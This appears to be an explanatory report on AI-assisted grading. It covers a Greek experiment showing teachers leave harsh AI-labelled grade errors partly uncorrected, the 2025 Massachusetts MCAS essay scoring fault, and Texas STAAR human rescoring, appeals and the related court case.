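| Average gap, colleague label | 1.384 | 1.930 |
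| Average gap, AI label | 1.584 | 1.813 |
| Adjusted difference | 0.300 | −0.108 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.104 to 0.496 | −0.627 to 0.412 |
| p-value | 0.003 | 0.685 |

The p-value of 0.003 means that if the label had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about three times in a thousand. (The paper's text prints slightly different averages from its table, such as 1.942 instead of 1.930, but the discrepancies are too small to matter.)

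Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap by 22 percent in the harsh case. This is the adjusted difference of 0.300 points divided by the 1.384-point gap under the colleague label. The adjustment accounts for differences between the groups in subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. Without it, the averages differ by 0.200 points, or 14 percent. Teachers were randomly assigned a label, so in theory the adjustment shouldn't matter much. But it raises the estimate by half, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 points, and an effect at the low end would be too small to matter much.

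In the lenient case, the experiment detected no difference between the labels. However, the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the harsh case, so the evidence is too weak to support the paper's summary that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well". A model that combined both cases provides better evidence that the direction of the mistake matters, because the label's effect on the gap differed significantly between the two cases.

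### How much of the error survived under either label

A teacher who did not change the grade would have a gap of 3 points. In the harsh case, the average gap was 46 percent of that under the colleague label and 53 percent under the AI label. In the lenient case, it was 64 percent under the colleague label and 60 percent under the AI label. Judging by these figures, disguising an AI's harsh grades as a colleague's would shrink the gap only from about 1.6 points to 1.3 or 1.4.

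The average gap between the teachers' grades and the fair grade can't show how the teachers went wrong. It would be 1.5 if half of them left the 5 unchanged and half gave the fair grade, but also if every teacher realized that 5 was too low and moved only halfway to the fair grade. The first pattern would suggest automation bias or simple inattention, and the second would suggest anchoring. Goulas and colleagues describe the teachers as strongly anchored on the suggested grade, whoever had supplied it.

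The larger gap in the lenient case doesn't necessarily mean that teachers are worse at noticing lenient errors. The news site Silicon Canals points out that a general tendency to grade upwards would bring teachers closer to the fair grade of 8 in the harsh case and take them further from the fair grade of 2 in the lenient one. Suppose that under the colleague label, the 5 pulled teachers 1.657 points away from the fair grade in both cases, and they also added 0.273 points out of generosity. The gap would then be 1.657 − 0.273 = 1.384 in the harsh case and 1.657 + 0.273 = 1.930 in the lenient one, which exactly matches the observed gaps.

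Some of that generosity may have been deliberate. Teachers commented at the end of the survey that grades should allow for illness, learning difficulties and problems at home. A teacher who gives a student a 3 instead of a 2 for one of these reasons hasn't overlooked the error.

The experiment had no group that graded the exercise without a suggested grade, so it can't show how much of the gap the 5 caused. Teachers graded a sample exercise unaided at the start, but the researchers used it only to gauge how generous each teacher was. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) registered a plan for a follow-up that could provide the missing comparison. About 1,500 teachers would grade short exercises with no suggestion, with an AI's grade, or with an AI's grade and a brief reason for it.

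The follow-up would also include some correct AI grades, which the first experiment left out. Reviewers can make correct grades wrong as well as fix wrong ones. If teachers defer more to an AI than to a colleague, they will presumably also leave more of its correct grades alone. If the AI is accurate enough, that benefit could outweigh the harm the Greek experiment found.

### Why the label might matter only for harsh grades

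Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. On this account, teachers trust a strict AI because it seems rigorous and overrule a generous one because it seems careless.

The results also fit a simpler explanation. If nearly all the teachers' grades fell between 5 and the fair grade, the average gaps imply these final grades:

| Fair grade | Average after a colleague's 5 | Average after an AI's 5 |
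|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Teachers gave lower grades under the AI label in both cases, so their grades were further from the fair one in the harsh case and closer to it in the lenient case. Perhaps teachers were slightly stricter whenever they thought an AI had graded first, rather than more trusting of the harsh AI than the lenient one. This explanation is also unproven, because the drop in the lenient case is too small to distinguish from chance. Correct AI grades would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a teacher who trusts the AI would leave a correct grade alone, while one who had become stricter would lower it.

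The second table also shows how far teachers correct score compression. An AI that gives a 5 both to work worth 8 and to work worth 2 has completely compressed its scores. After the teachers' review, the AI-labelled grades for good and bad work were 2.6 points apart on average, instead of the correct 6. The teachers restored less than half of the difference, even though the right and wrong answers were marked for them.

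Real AI graders make errors in both directions. ChatGPT was more generous than the Cardiff markers, but the models in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* tended to score essays lower than human raters did. Students have good reason to challenge a grade that is too low but none to report one that is too high, so correcting lenient errors depends more on the reviewer. In the Greek experiment, reviewers left more lenient errors than harsh ones uncorrected.

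The finding about direction also needs replication because it may not have been planned in advance. Registering a plan before a study lets readers tell a predicted result from one found by splitting the data in different ways. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, registered a study of 600 teachers, with a human label for half and an AI label for the other half. They planned to measure how close the teachers' grades came to the first grader's. The public entry doesn't mention harsh and lenient cases or the grading fairness gap, although the researchers may have included them in information the registry keeps private.

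The AI label appears to have had almost no effect on the outcome in the public entry. It kept grades closer to the 5 in the harsh case but moved them slightly further from it in the lenient case. If nearly all grades fell between 5 and the fair grade, the label brought them closer to the 5 by only about 0.04 points on average across both cases, or 0.10 points with the adjusted figures. The evidence that teachers defer especially to AI therefore depends on looking at the harsh and lenient cases separately.

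### Teachers' stated distrust of AI

The teachers expressed little trust in AI graders. On Goulas and colleagues' scale from −5 to 5, they averaged 0.03 on whether AI grades fairly, −1.03 on whether they would let it grade, and −1.33 on whether that would be ethical. They were not hostile to AI in general, as 48 percent used it at least weekly to prepare lessons. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar views among 19 American schoolteachers in a pilot, who valued an AI platform's quick comments but distrusted its scores and wanted human oversight.

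Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". This is true of the group, but the published averages don't show that the teachers who distrusted AI were the ones who deferred to it. Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations of about 3 points, so many teachers must have viewed AI grading favourably. They may have been the ones who let the harsh grade stand.

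To explain the label's effect, Goulas and colleagues had the teachers rate the first grader's ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and reasoning. They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the effect passes through a rating, meaning that the label changes the rating and the rating is associated with a different grade. In the harsh case, perceived ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300-point effect (73 percent) and perceived responsibility for 0.143 (about 47 percent). The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the ratings overlap and each analysis looked at only one of them.

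The analysis is weak evidence about what the teachers were thinking, because they rated the grader only after entering their own grade. A teacher who has just kept a 5 from a colleague or an AI has a motive to call that grader competent. The researchers chose this order so that the questions couldn't influence the grade, and they describe the results as suggestive.

The paper also seems to contradict itself on the main point. It reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, though by less in the harsh case. But it explains the harsh result by saying that the AI label raised perceived ability, which led teachers to correct less of the error.

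### Which teachers deferred to the AI

In the harsh case, the AI label had a significant effect in some groups of teachers:

| Group | Extra gap under the AI label | Comparison group with no significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities teachers | 0.533 | Science and mathematics teachers |
| Teachers more confident with technology | 0.486 | Less confident teachers |
| Teachers under 51 | 0.463 | Older teachers |
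| Teachers with a master's or doctorate | 0.442 | Teachers with only a bachelor's degree |

Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* concludes that younger, better-qualified and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The figures don't establish this, because they measure how much the AI label changed a group's grading rather than how well the group graded. Younger teachers could have corrected more of the AI's error than older teachers did and still shown a larger label effect, if they corrected even more of the error when it came from a colleague.

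Finding a significant effect in one group but not in another also doesn't prove that the two groups differ. Goulas and colleagues advise caution themselves because the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age. The result for confidence with technology needs particular care. The median teacher rated themselves 4 out of 5, so the "less confident" half probably includes many people who are quite comfortable with computers.

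The results give a school some reason not to assume that its keenest AI users will be its best reviewers. Choosing reviewers by age or subject would go much further than the results support.

### Other experiments with AI scores in view

Other studies also find that a visible AI score changes people's grades, but they differ on how far people defer to it. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) worked with a charity in Ghana that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools. Its evaluators scored application essays from 1 to 5, then saw GPT-4's grade and could change their own. When an evaluator's first grade differed from GPT-4's, the final grade still differed in 80.6 percent of cases.

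This looks like the opposite of automation bias, but the Ghanaian evaluators had chosen a grade before they saw the AI's, whereas the Greek teachers saw the 5 first. The Ghanaian evaluators revised their grade in 62 percent of cases when GPT-4's was lower, but in only 23 percent when it was higher. As in Greece, a harsh AI grade seems to have influenced graders more than a lenient one.

The difference in Ghana may have a more ordinary explanation. GPT-4 gave the higher grade in 87 percent of the disagreements, so evaluators who noticed this could reasonably discount its high grades and take a rare low one seriously. The study also didn't show any evaluators a second opinion from a person, so its results can't establish whether they would have treated a colleague's grade differently.

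The experiment in Ghana by Awuah and colleagues also shows that overruling an AI isn't always an improvement, so not every override should be counted as a corrected error. The charity's interviewers didn't know who had selected each applicant. They made offers to about 21 percent of all applicants whom evaluators had screened alone, and the rate was about 17 percentage points higher when GPT-4 had done the screening. GPT-4 let more people through to interview, but its top-ranked applicants also did better than an equal number of the evaluators' top-ranked applicants. When evaluators could see GPT-4's grades, they took 13 to 17 percent longer per answer, and the applicants did not do significantly better than those whom evaluators had screened unaided. The interviews tested applicants as future teachers and didn't test their essays, so these results don't prove that GPT-4's grades were right.

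In an earlier study, seeing an AI's scores made human scores more accurate on average. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) reports that experts' agreement with the reference scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), rose from 0.71 to 0.77 when the experts could see an LLM's scores and comments. The scoring system alone reached 0.73. With the same help, novices scored about as well as experts.

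But on essays for which the model had low confidence, experts reached 0.68 and novices 0.57. These essays may simply be harder to score, so the drop doesn't prove that bad AI scores misled anyone. Still, the novices' new skill seems to have depended on the AI being right. The study is compatible with the Greek one, because teachers who are drawn towards a suggested score will grade better or worse depending on whether that score is good. A school that measured only average agreement could find that AI help had improved its teachers' grading while they were still accepting many of the worst errors.

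### How real marking would differ

The Greek teachers had an unusually easy task because they only had to count correct answers, not read an essay or judge an argument. Goulas and colleagues made the task easy so that they could measure reluctance to overrule a grade separately from difficulty in finding the right one. In ordinary marking, a teacher faces both problems. If an AI gives a 63 to an essay that deserves a 72, the teacher can't find the right mark by counting correct answers.

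Real AI graders usually explain their grades, and a fluent explanation could make a wrong grade more convincing. They are also right much of the time, which can make reviewers less watchful, and an experiment with a single grade per teacher can't measure this effect. Fatigue and deadlines would make reviewers even more likely to miss errors.

But the survey also lacked some of the things that make teachers careful, since no student would receive the grade and no parent would ask about it. The median teacher finished 21 questions in 7.2 minutes, about 20 seconds each. Some of the gap may be due to haste that these teachers wouldn't show when grading their own class. Teachers who used one system repeatedly could also learn how it tends to grade, as the evaluators in Ghana perhaps did, and a few absurd errors could make them stop trusting it altogether.

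Real marking would probably leave more of a three-point error in place than the survey did, because a teacher who skims an essay has little to go on except the suggested grade. The extra effect of the AI label could be larger or smaller than in the survey, because it depends on what teachers think of the particular system, which a survey with a one-line label doesn't measure. The participants were also somewhat unusual. Their average age was 49, compared with 40 for Greek schoolteachers, and they had four times the usual share of doctorates.

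Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered a plan for a larger experiment meant to resemble classroom marking more closely. In it, 3,000 teachers would mark real handwritten scripts. A third would have no AI, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and a third would have an assistant that the researchers had set up to be either fair or harsh. The researchers would also vary the student's name, so the experiment could show whether AI help reduces or increases teachers' own bias.

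### Training teachers to oversee AI

Megalokonomou and her colleagues are developing a training programme for teachers. She told Monash University that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong" and that teachers need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. The Greek results support her first point, because the teachers were already sceptical of AI grading and a general warning would have added little to what they already believed.

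There is little evidence yet that training works. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an online guide based on the Greek experiment, cites a preprint by Puppart and Aru reporting that a short AI literacy course did not reduce over-reliance. Longer practice with feedback might do better. Teachers could grade scripts with planted errors, then see which errors they missed and whether more of those were harsh or lenient.

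When a grade is the sum of marks for separate answers, ordinary software can add them up and reject a wrong total, such as a 5 that should be an 8. This check would have prevented every error in the Greek experiment without better reviewers. It would also have left the teachers free to judge whether each answer was right, which adding up marks can't determine.

For essays, where no such check exists, a school would have to test its training. It could randomly assign teachers to receive the training now or later, then give both groups a mixture of correct, harsh and lenient AI grades. Including correct grades would show whether the training had improved teachers' judgement or only made them more suspicious.

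## Massachusetts: 1,400 wrong essay scores and a 10 percent human check

The Greek teachers each had a grade to accept or change, but in a state exam, most machine scores go out without a teacher's approval, and people check only a fraction of them. In 2025, Massachusetts used a program to score the essays in its school tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), and people also scored 10 percent of them. About 1,400 essays got wrong scores, and the state found out after a teacher in Lowell reported a problem.

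### The error in Lowell

In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School noticed that some students' scores did not fit their essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, described three of the essays to Boston.com for its September article *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and Crocker-Roberge gave it a 6. In grades 3 and 4, where the whole English test is worth 44 points, a six-point error lowers a student's score by almost 14 percent of the available points.

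The state's contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. It also rechecked the distribution of scores in randomly chosen batches. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) said the error affected roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts, and blamed a "temporary technical issue". DESE also described this as an average of one or two students per district, but its other figures give an average of nearly ten essays per district.

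DESE did not explain what the technical issue was. A newsletter from ClassCloud, an AI company, reports that Crocker-Roberge went through nearly 1,000 essays and found that the program took points off when students quoted the reading passage without quotation marks. If so, the program was applying a bad rule, which a temporary fault would be unlikely to cause. But this account is second-hand, and the Boston.com article doesn't mention this finding.

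### How the machine became the first reader

Massachusetts had been considering automated essay scoring since 2018, partly because it could get results to schools and parents sooner, as DESE (2019) told the state's education board. At first, automated scoring had little effect on students' scores. According to DESE's *2023 Next-Generation MCAS and MCAS-Alt Technical Report* (2024), a person scored every essay in grades 3 to 8 in 2023. For ten essay questions, a program from the testing company Pearson then independently scored 10 percent of the answers. The person's score stood if the two scores differed by one point, and a senior scorer decided if they differed by more.

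The program did well in this role. Pearson tested it on essays with known scores, which were also given to human scorers without identifying them. On eight of the ten questions, the program matched the known score for ideas at least as often as people did. These results were reasonable evidence for giving it more responsibility, but they measured its accuracy when it worked normally, not how often it might malfunction.

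By 2025 the program and the people had swapped roles. According to DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, in grades 3 to 8 the program gives the first score and trained people give a "read-behind" score on 10 percent of answers. In grade 10, a person and the program both score every essay.

The program was apparently new too. Rhode Island uses the same tests under licence, and the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026) describes how Measurement Inc. scored the essays with its Project Essay Grade, a modern version of the 1966 program. For each question, the company aimed to collect about 2,000 essays with human scores, using 85 percent to train the program and the rest to test it. The program's quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) with the human scores was between 0.79 and 0.94, well above the required 0.65. But the test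 used essays from an earlier trial of the questions, so it couldn't reveal a fault that arose during the real scoring.

### What a random sample could have shown

The illustrative calculation below assumes that people reread a random tenth of all 750,000 essays without seeing the program's scores, which may not be what happened.

About 0.19 percent of the scores were wrong. A random sample of 75,000 essays would therefore have given human reviewers about 140 wrongly scored essays, and the chance of it containing none is practically zero.

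Wrong scores in the sample are harder to notice because readers often disagree anyway. Suppose the person and the program normally give the same score to 70 percent of essays, the level of agreement human scorers must reach before they may start work. The sample would contain about 22,500 ordinary disagreements. If the person also disagreed with all 140 wrong scores, overall agreement would fall from 70 percent to 69.87 percent. Chance alone typically shifts agreement in a sample of this size by √(0.7 × 0.3 / 75,000), or 0.17 percentage points, so the fall would be too small to notice.

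Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people score only 10 percent of essays may not be enough for high-stakes tests. A bigger sample would correct more essays. But if people read 20 percent, agreement would still be about 69.87 percent, and a supervisor watching that figure would see nothing unusual.

Dividing the same sample into smaller groups would help much more. Suppose that all 1,400 wrong scores came from one run of 5,000 essays, scored while the fault lasted:

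| Essays compared | Reread by a person | Wrong scores among them | Normal agreement | Agreement with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 75,000 | 140 | 70% | 69.9% |
| The faulty run | 500 | 140 | 70% | 50.4% |

Chance typically moves agreement by about 2 points in a group of 500, so a fall of nearly 20 points would be unmistakable. DESE hasn't said whether the errors came close together, but a "temporary" problem suggests they did. Comparing agreement by hour, question and batch requires no extra reading.

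### Rules that look for strange scores

A testing agency can also look for individual scores that are unlikely to be right. The simplest rule, which Massachusetts used in 2023, is to have a senior scorer review every gap of more than one point. This would have caught the Lowell zero if that essay had been in the sample. Essays in grades 3 to 5 get up to 4 points for ideas and 3 for conventions, so a correct total of 6 means the zero was at least two points too low on both. The rule might have missed the other two Lowell essays, because a one-point gap is ordinary and a two-point gap in the total could be one point on each part.

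This rule corrects wrong scores but may not reveal what caused them. When two people scored the short written answers in the 2025 English tests for grades 3 and 4, they differed by more than one point on 3 to 6 percent of them. At that rate, a sample of 75,000 essays would produce between 2,400 and 4,400 such gaps. Senior scorers could settle them one at a time without realising that up to 140 had the same cause. Gaps of four points or more would be a better sign of a fault, because trained readers should almost never be that far apart.

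Another rule is to have a person read every essay that gets a zero, whether or not it falls in the random tenth. If 1 percent of essays got a zero, people would have 7,500 to read, far fewer than in the random sample. They would have found the Lowell zero, but not the two smaller errors. New Zealand did something similar for its national writing test after a review by the New Zealand Council for Educational Research (2026) identified six outliers. The qualifications authority investigated them and added "guardrails" meant to pick out problem essays for possible human marking.

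The state could also compare each essay's score with the student's other answers. In grades 3 and 4, 34 of the 44 points come from questions that a computer marks against a key. A student who gets nearly all of those right but a zero on the essay may have left it unfinished or may read better than they write, but somebody should look at the essay. A program could list these essays in minutes.

### Was the 10 percent a random sample?

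The Rhode Island report describes a different use of the 10 percent. The program's score counted for the 90 percent of essays on which its confidence was highest, and expert scorers scored the rest. Nobody compared human and machine scores on the same essay, so the report has no agreement rate for the 2025 essays. If Massachusetts used the same procedure, people saw only the essays the program was least sure about. In that case, the estimate of 140 wrong scores doesn't apply, and there was no agreement rate that could have revealed a problem.

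The report gives some reason to think it did, because it describes scoring the two states' answers in a single pool. But a DESE spokesperson told Boston.com that people score 10 percent of the essays to compare the scores and look for discrepancies. Both accounts could be true if Massachusetts made extra comparisons of its own. Neither account explains why the human check did not flag the wrong scores.

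The software also sent an essay to a person automatically if scoring timed out, an internal error occurred, the text contained unreadable characters or the student had copied too much of the passage. The copying check might be relevant to ClassCloud's account of unmarked quotations. None of these safeguards would catch a fault that produced a normal-looking score. The software recorded empty essays as blank without sending them to anyone, so no scorer would find out if an essay's text went missing between two computer systems. There is no evidence that this happened in Lowell, and it couldn't explain the scores that were off by only one or two points.

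### Why a teacher noticed

Unlike the scorers who check MCAS essays, the Lowell teacher knew the students and had an opinion of their writing before seeing any scores, so a zero for a child who writes well would look wrong immediately. This is a big advantage over the teachers in the Greek experiment, who saw an unfamiliar student's work and a suggested grade at the same time.

The teacher may not have known that a program had scored the essays. DESE's *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (2025), a set of training slides for schools, listed them under "hand-scored" items.

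The teacher could compare essays with scores only because Massachusetts lets schools see results before they are final. In 2025, schools could download early data over the summer, including some of the essays. They could report mistakes during a "discrepancy" window from 6 to 11 August, according to DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025). Boston.com placed the teacher's report within the discrepancy period, but the report came in mid-July, about three weeks before the window opened, so the teacher was presumably using the early data.

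The official reporting window would have been a poor way to find wrong essay scores. It included only four working days, during the school holidays, and DESE refused late reports. It was also designed for clerical mistakes, such as a wrong student number or a medical absence recorded as an ordinary one. In grades 3 to 8, schools received only about half of the essays. If the errors were randomly distributed, teachers could not have read about 700 of the 1,400 essays with wrong scores.

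Parents couldn't help because they couldn't see the early results. In DESE's *Early Release Data Webinar* (2025), an official acknowledged that parents would be curious but told schools not to share the data. Families received their reports after the results became public in late September, when the window had been closed for weeks.

Teachers seem to have missed most of the errors even though they had the essays. Wrong scores affected 145 districts, but Boston.com mentions a report from only one, Lowell. Many of the errors may have been only a point or two, which would not have stood out. It was lucky that one error was a zero for a good essay and that a teacher was looking at the results in July.

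One report was enough, however, because Cognia then searched for other essays with the same fault. Students in the other districts got their scores corrected even if their own teachers had noticed nothing. A teacher who reports a wrong grade to someone who can search the whole system, instead of only changing it in class, can help hundreds of students rather than one.

### What changed in 2026

DESE doesn't appear to have announced any change to essay scoring after the error. None of the headings in its *Student Assessment Updates* from November 2025 to November 2026 mentions one, although a December 2025 item headed "MCAS English Language Arts (ELA) Updates" could cover one. It is unclear whether people scored a larger share of the essays in 2026, or whether the essays they scored were chosen differently.

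Schools again received essays and scores early. The full English results came out on 18 June, almost seven weeks before the official window of 5 to 10 August, so teachers had time to check them. According to DESE's *MCAS Early Release Data* (2026), the form for reporting discrepancies covers student numbers, accommodations for disabilities and other needs, participation and duplicate records, but it still has no category for an essay score that looks wrong.

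DESE did give schools a new file in 2026 with their average score on each question and the number of students who left it blank. The file could expose a fault that wiped out a whole class's essays, but not a single error like the Lowell zero, because one score that is six points too low lowers a 60-student average by only 0.1 points. The state also planned to open an online portal for families on 14 August, four days after the deadline for schools to report mistakes.

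## Texas: human rescoring of machine-scored exams

Texas gives schools a more direct way to challenge an essay score than Massachusetts does. A district can request a human rescore of any written answer on the state tests, and it pays $50 if the score doesn't change. Districts made 64,489 requests for the spring 2026 reading tests, and more than 13,300 scores rose, according to Megan Menchaca's Texas Tribune article *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). Ordinary disagreement between scorers could have raised about the same share, though critics of the state's scoring engine cite such figures. The third-grade results from 2025 are much harder to explain by scorer disagreement.

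### How Texas chooses the answers people read

Since December 2023, the engine has scored every written answer in English first, while people score all the answers in Spanish. On the spring 2024 reading tests, about 28 percent of 9.69 million answers went to people, according to the Texas Education Agency. The system picked 9.6 percent of answers at random to monitor the engine. It sent another 16.4 percent because the engine had low confidence in its score, and 2.3 percent because the vocabulary or the score looked unusual. The low-confidence share exceeded the planned 10 percent because the state reprogrammed the engine on that spring's answers soon after testing ended, and people scored any answer that either version had scored with low confidence.

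When a person scores an answer, that score replaces the engine's. Two people read each essay, and each gives it up to 3 points for ideas and 2 for conventions. The state adds their scores, so an essay is worth up to 10 points.

Some answers get a zero and are excluded from the random sample. They include essays that are blank, have fewer than nine words or copy about 80 percent of their text from the passage or question. In spring 2024, about 10 percent of all essays and 16 percent of third-grade essays got a zero under rules of this kind. Most surely deserved it, but nobody checks them unless a district requests a rescore.

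### Why the state uses an engine

Texas has needed far more scoring since 2023, when a state law limited multiple-choice questions to 75 percent of the points on a test. Students wrote about 15.8 million answers in 2024, and the law gives the state 21 days to report the results. The Texas Education Agency estimates that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it has so far saved a net $9.8 million, after hiring almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than the roughly 15,000 it hired in 2023.

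### The growth in requests

The Dallas school district was one of the first to ask for rescores on a large scale. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gives the district's results for 2024 and 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarizes the Tribune's October report, gives the district's 2026 results.

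| | Requests | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Texas reading tests, spring 2024 | 2,758 | Not reported |
| Texas reading tests, 2025 | 21,620 | About 28% by late July |
| Texas reading tests, spring 2026 | 64,489 | About 21% |
| Dallas, 2024 | More than 4,600 | 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas, 2026 | More than 5,100 | 34% |

Dallas's 2024 figure is larger than the statewide figure, so the two must count different things. Dallas may have counted several answers from one test, or included other subjects or test dates.

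Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told the Tribune that requests grew because superintendents and the media publicized them. Requests tripled in 2026, but the number of raised scores only doubled. This would fit with districts having sent their most doubtful scores first and later sending ones that were less likely to be raised.

In September 2026, the state announced that about 27,200 students, separate from the 13,300, had gained credit on the reading tests. Menchaca (2026), in *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve*, explains that the extra credit came from the state's annual review of "text entry" questions, where students type a number, word or phrase. The review covered more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores on about 1.7 percent of them. The engine had scored none of these answers, so the review provides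 no evidence about the engine. It does show that the state can correct thousands of scores without waiting for a complaint, since the districts hadn't appealed.

### How many scores would rise anyway

The state doesn't lower a score after a rescore. Suppose a person rescores 1,000 random essays and gives 230 a higher score, 230 a lower one and 540 the same. The state would report 230 increases and no reductions, even though the person scored no more leniently than the engine.

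These invented figures are close to what the state's data imply. In the random sample from spring 2024, the engine's score for ideas exactly matched the human score on 49 to 59 percent of essays, depending on the grade level, so a human reading would have changed the score on the other 41 to 51 percent. The engine's and human scores were similar on average, so roughly half of those changes would have been increases, and 20 to 25 percent of essays would have gained points for ideas. In 2026, 21 percent of the scores that districts questioned rose.

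The comparison is rough because districts can also send short answers, on which people and the engine agree more often, and because an essay can gain points for conventions as well as ideas. Districts also choose which tests to send, which should push the rate up. They may look for essays that seem better than their scores, and low scores have more room to rise. But they may also send a test because the student is just short of passing, whether or not the score looks wrong. The 2026 rate doesn't show that the engine was accurate, but it gives no sign of unusual trouble.

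The random sample is better evidence of whether the engine is too harsh, because nobody chose the essays and the human score could be lower as well as higher. On a 10-point scale, the engine's average essay score in spring 2024 ranged from 0.10 points below the human average to 0.21 points above it, depending on the grade level. The engine therefore wasn't generally harsh on the sampled essays, which excluded automatic zeros.

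The state's defence also relies on the misleading statistic that less than 0.5 percent of written answers on the 2026 reading tests changed score. A score could change only if someone questioned it. About 3.2 million students took those tests, and the requests for rescoring covered only about 2 percent of that number. If a second reader would have raised a fifth of all the essay scores, appeals raised only about 2 percent of that fifth.

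### The third-grade results

In 2025 Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85 percent came back with higher scores. Nearly 40 percent gained at least 4 points out of 10. Scores also rose on about 70 percent of the third-grade tests sent from across the state. Stephanie Elizalde, the Dallas superintendent, asked what had happened in third grade.

Ordinary disagreement would have raised perhaps a quarter of these scores. Careful selection seems unlikely to explain the rest, although a teacher who could spot every underscored essay would in theory succeed every time. Only about 30 percent of Dallas's requests in other grades and subjects succeeded, and it's hard to see why its staff would have been so much better at picking third-grade tests.

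A rule in the rubric may explain the size of the gains. An essay that gets zero for ideas must also get zero for conventions. If both readers' scores for ideas rise from 0 to 1, the essay gains 2 points and can earn up to 4 more for conventions, for a total gain of up to 6 points. The rule doesn't explain why so many scores were too low.

The automatic zeros may have caused some of the trouble, since they were most common in third grade in 2024. An eight-year-old who copied several sentences from the passage and added a few of their own might get a zero that a person would not have given. This is speculation, because the published figures don't include how many of the raised scores started at zero. The state could check by comparing human and engine scores in its random sample of third-grade essays from 2025, and by having people read a second sample drawn from the automatic zeros.

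### Why the 58 percent figure isn't an error rate

Of the scores that rose in 2026, the engine had given 58 percent and people had given 42 percent, though people score only about a quarter of the answers. These figures aren't enough to determine whether the engine or people make more mistakes.

Neither conclusion follows, because the state hasn't reported how many of the 64,489 requests concerned computer scores and how many concerned human ones. The 58 percent comes to about 7,700 scores and the 42 percent to about 5,600. The table shows what the success rates would be for different splits of the requests.

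| Assumed share of requests about computer scores | Computer scores that rose | Human scores that rose |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

Even the true split would show only how often appeals succeed. A comparison of the accuracy of people and the engine would also have to account for people scoring the harder answers. In spring 2024, two people gave the same score for ideas to 49 to 63 percent of the essays on which the engine had low confidence, compared with 60 to 69 percent of essays in the random sample. A third person would presumably change many of the scores on the low-confidence essays too.

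The 42 percent shows that human scorers gave some students scores that another person would raise. If Texas returned to scoring everything by hand, districts would still have many scores to appeal.

### The districts' case and the court ruling

Test scores feed into the A-to-F rating that Texas gives every school and district. In August 2024 five districts sued the state's education commissioner, Mike Morath, to stop that year's ratings, and 28 more joined. They argued, among other things, that the automated scoring made the tests unreliable. Their administrators described sudden drops in results that they couldn't explain, and said that many of the scores they questioned rose when people rescored them.

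The Fifteenth Court of Appeals dismissed the case, *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*, on 3 July 2025. It held that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right'". It also held that only an expert could testify about whether a test is reliable, and the districts had called no experts. The state had called several, including Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests. Ho testified that the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement, not to the scoring system.

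The court didn't have to decide how accurate the engine was, because the commissioner is immune from suit unless he exceeds his legal powers, and state law doesn't say whether people or machines must score the tests. The court found that the districts had no competent evidence against the engine and that Morath had acted lawfully.

The court was right that a second score isn't automatically the correct one. But Texas's own rules make the human score official when a person and the engine disagree. Two students could write equally good essays and get different scores because the random check picked only one of them. The student it missed can fairly ask for the same treatment, even if nobody can prove the engine was wrong.

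The court also warned that some strange results are bound to occur by chance among more than 100 million test questions. Chance is a good explanation for a few odd scores from one school, but a poor one for the third-grade results, which came from hundreds of tests and became public four weeks after the ruling.

The districts had asked the state for records of rescoring requests and essay scores, which might have helped their case. A partly dissenting judge would have let the state publish the ratings but kept the case open so that the districts could gather evidence. The majority objected that this would mean searching through millions of answers.

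In the small Alpine district in West Texas, 37 percent of the 79 tests sent for rescoring in 2025 received higher scores. An agency official told the superintendent, Michelle Rinehart, that requests concerned both human and machine scores, that districts tend to send tests with a reasonable chance of a change, and that the changes reflected "the inherent variability in evaluating writing". Rinehart accepted that writing scores vary, but objected that school ratings are calculated as if they were exact. Her objection is strong, because if a second reader would change nearly half of the ideas scores, a school that misses a B by one point may have missed it by chance.

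### Who can afford to appeal

A raised score can change a student's class schedule. Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas had 59 tests rescored in 2025, and 22 received higher scores. Seven students went from failing to passing their English test. Some of them avoided a remedial class, and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team.

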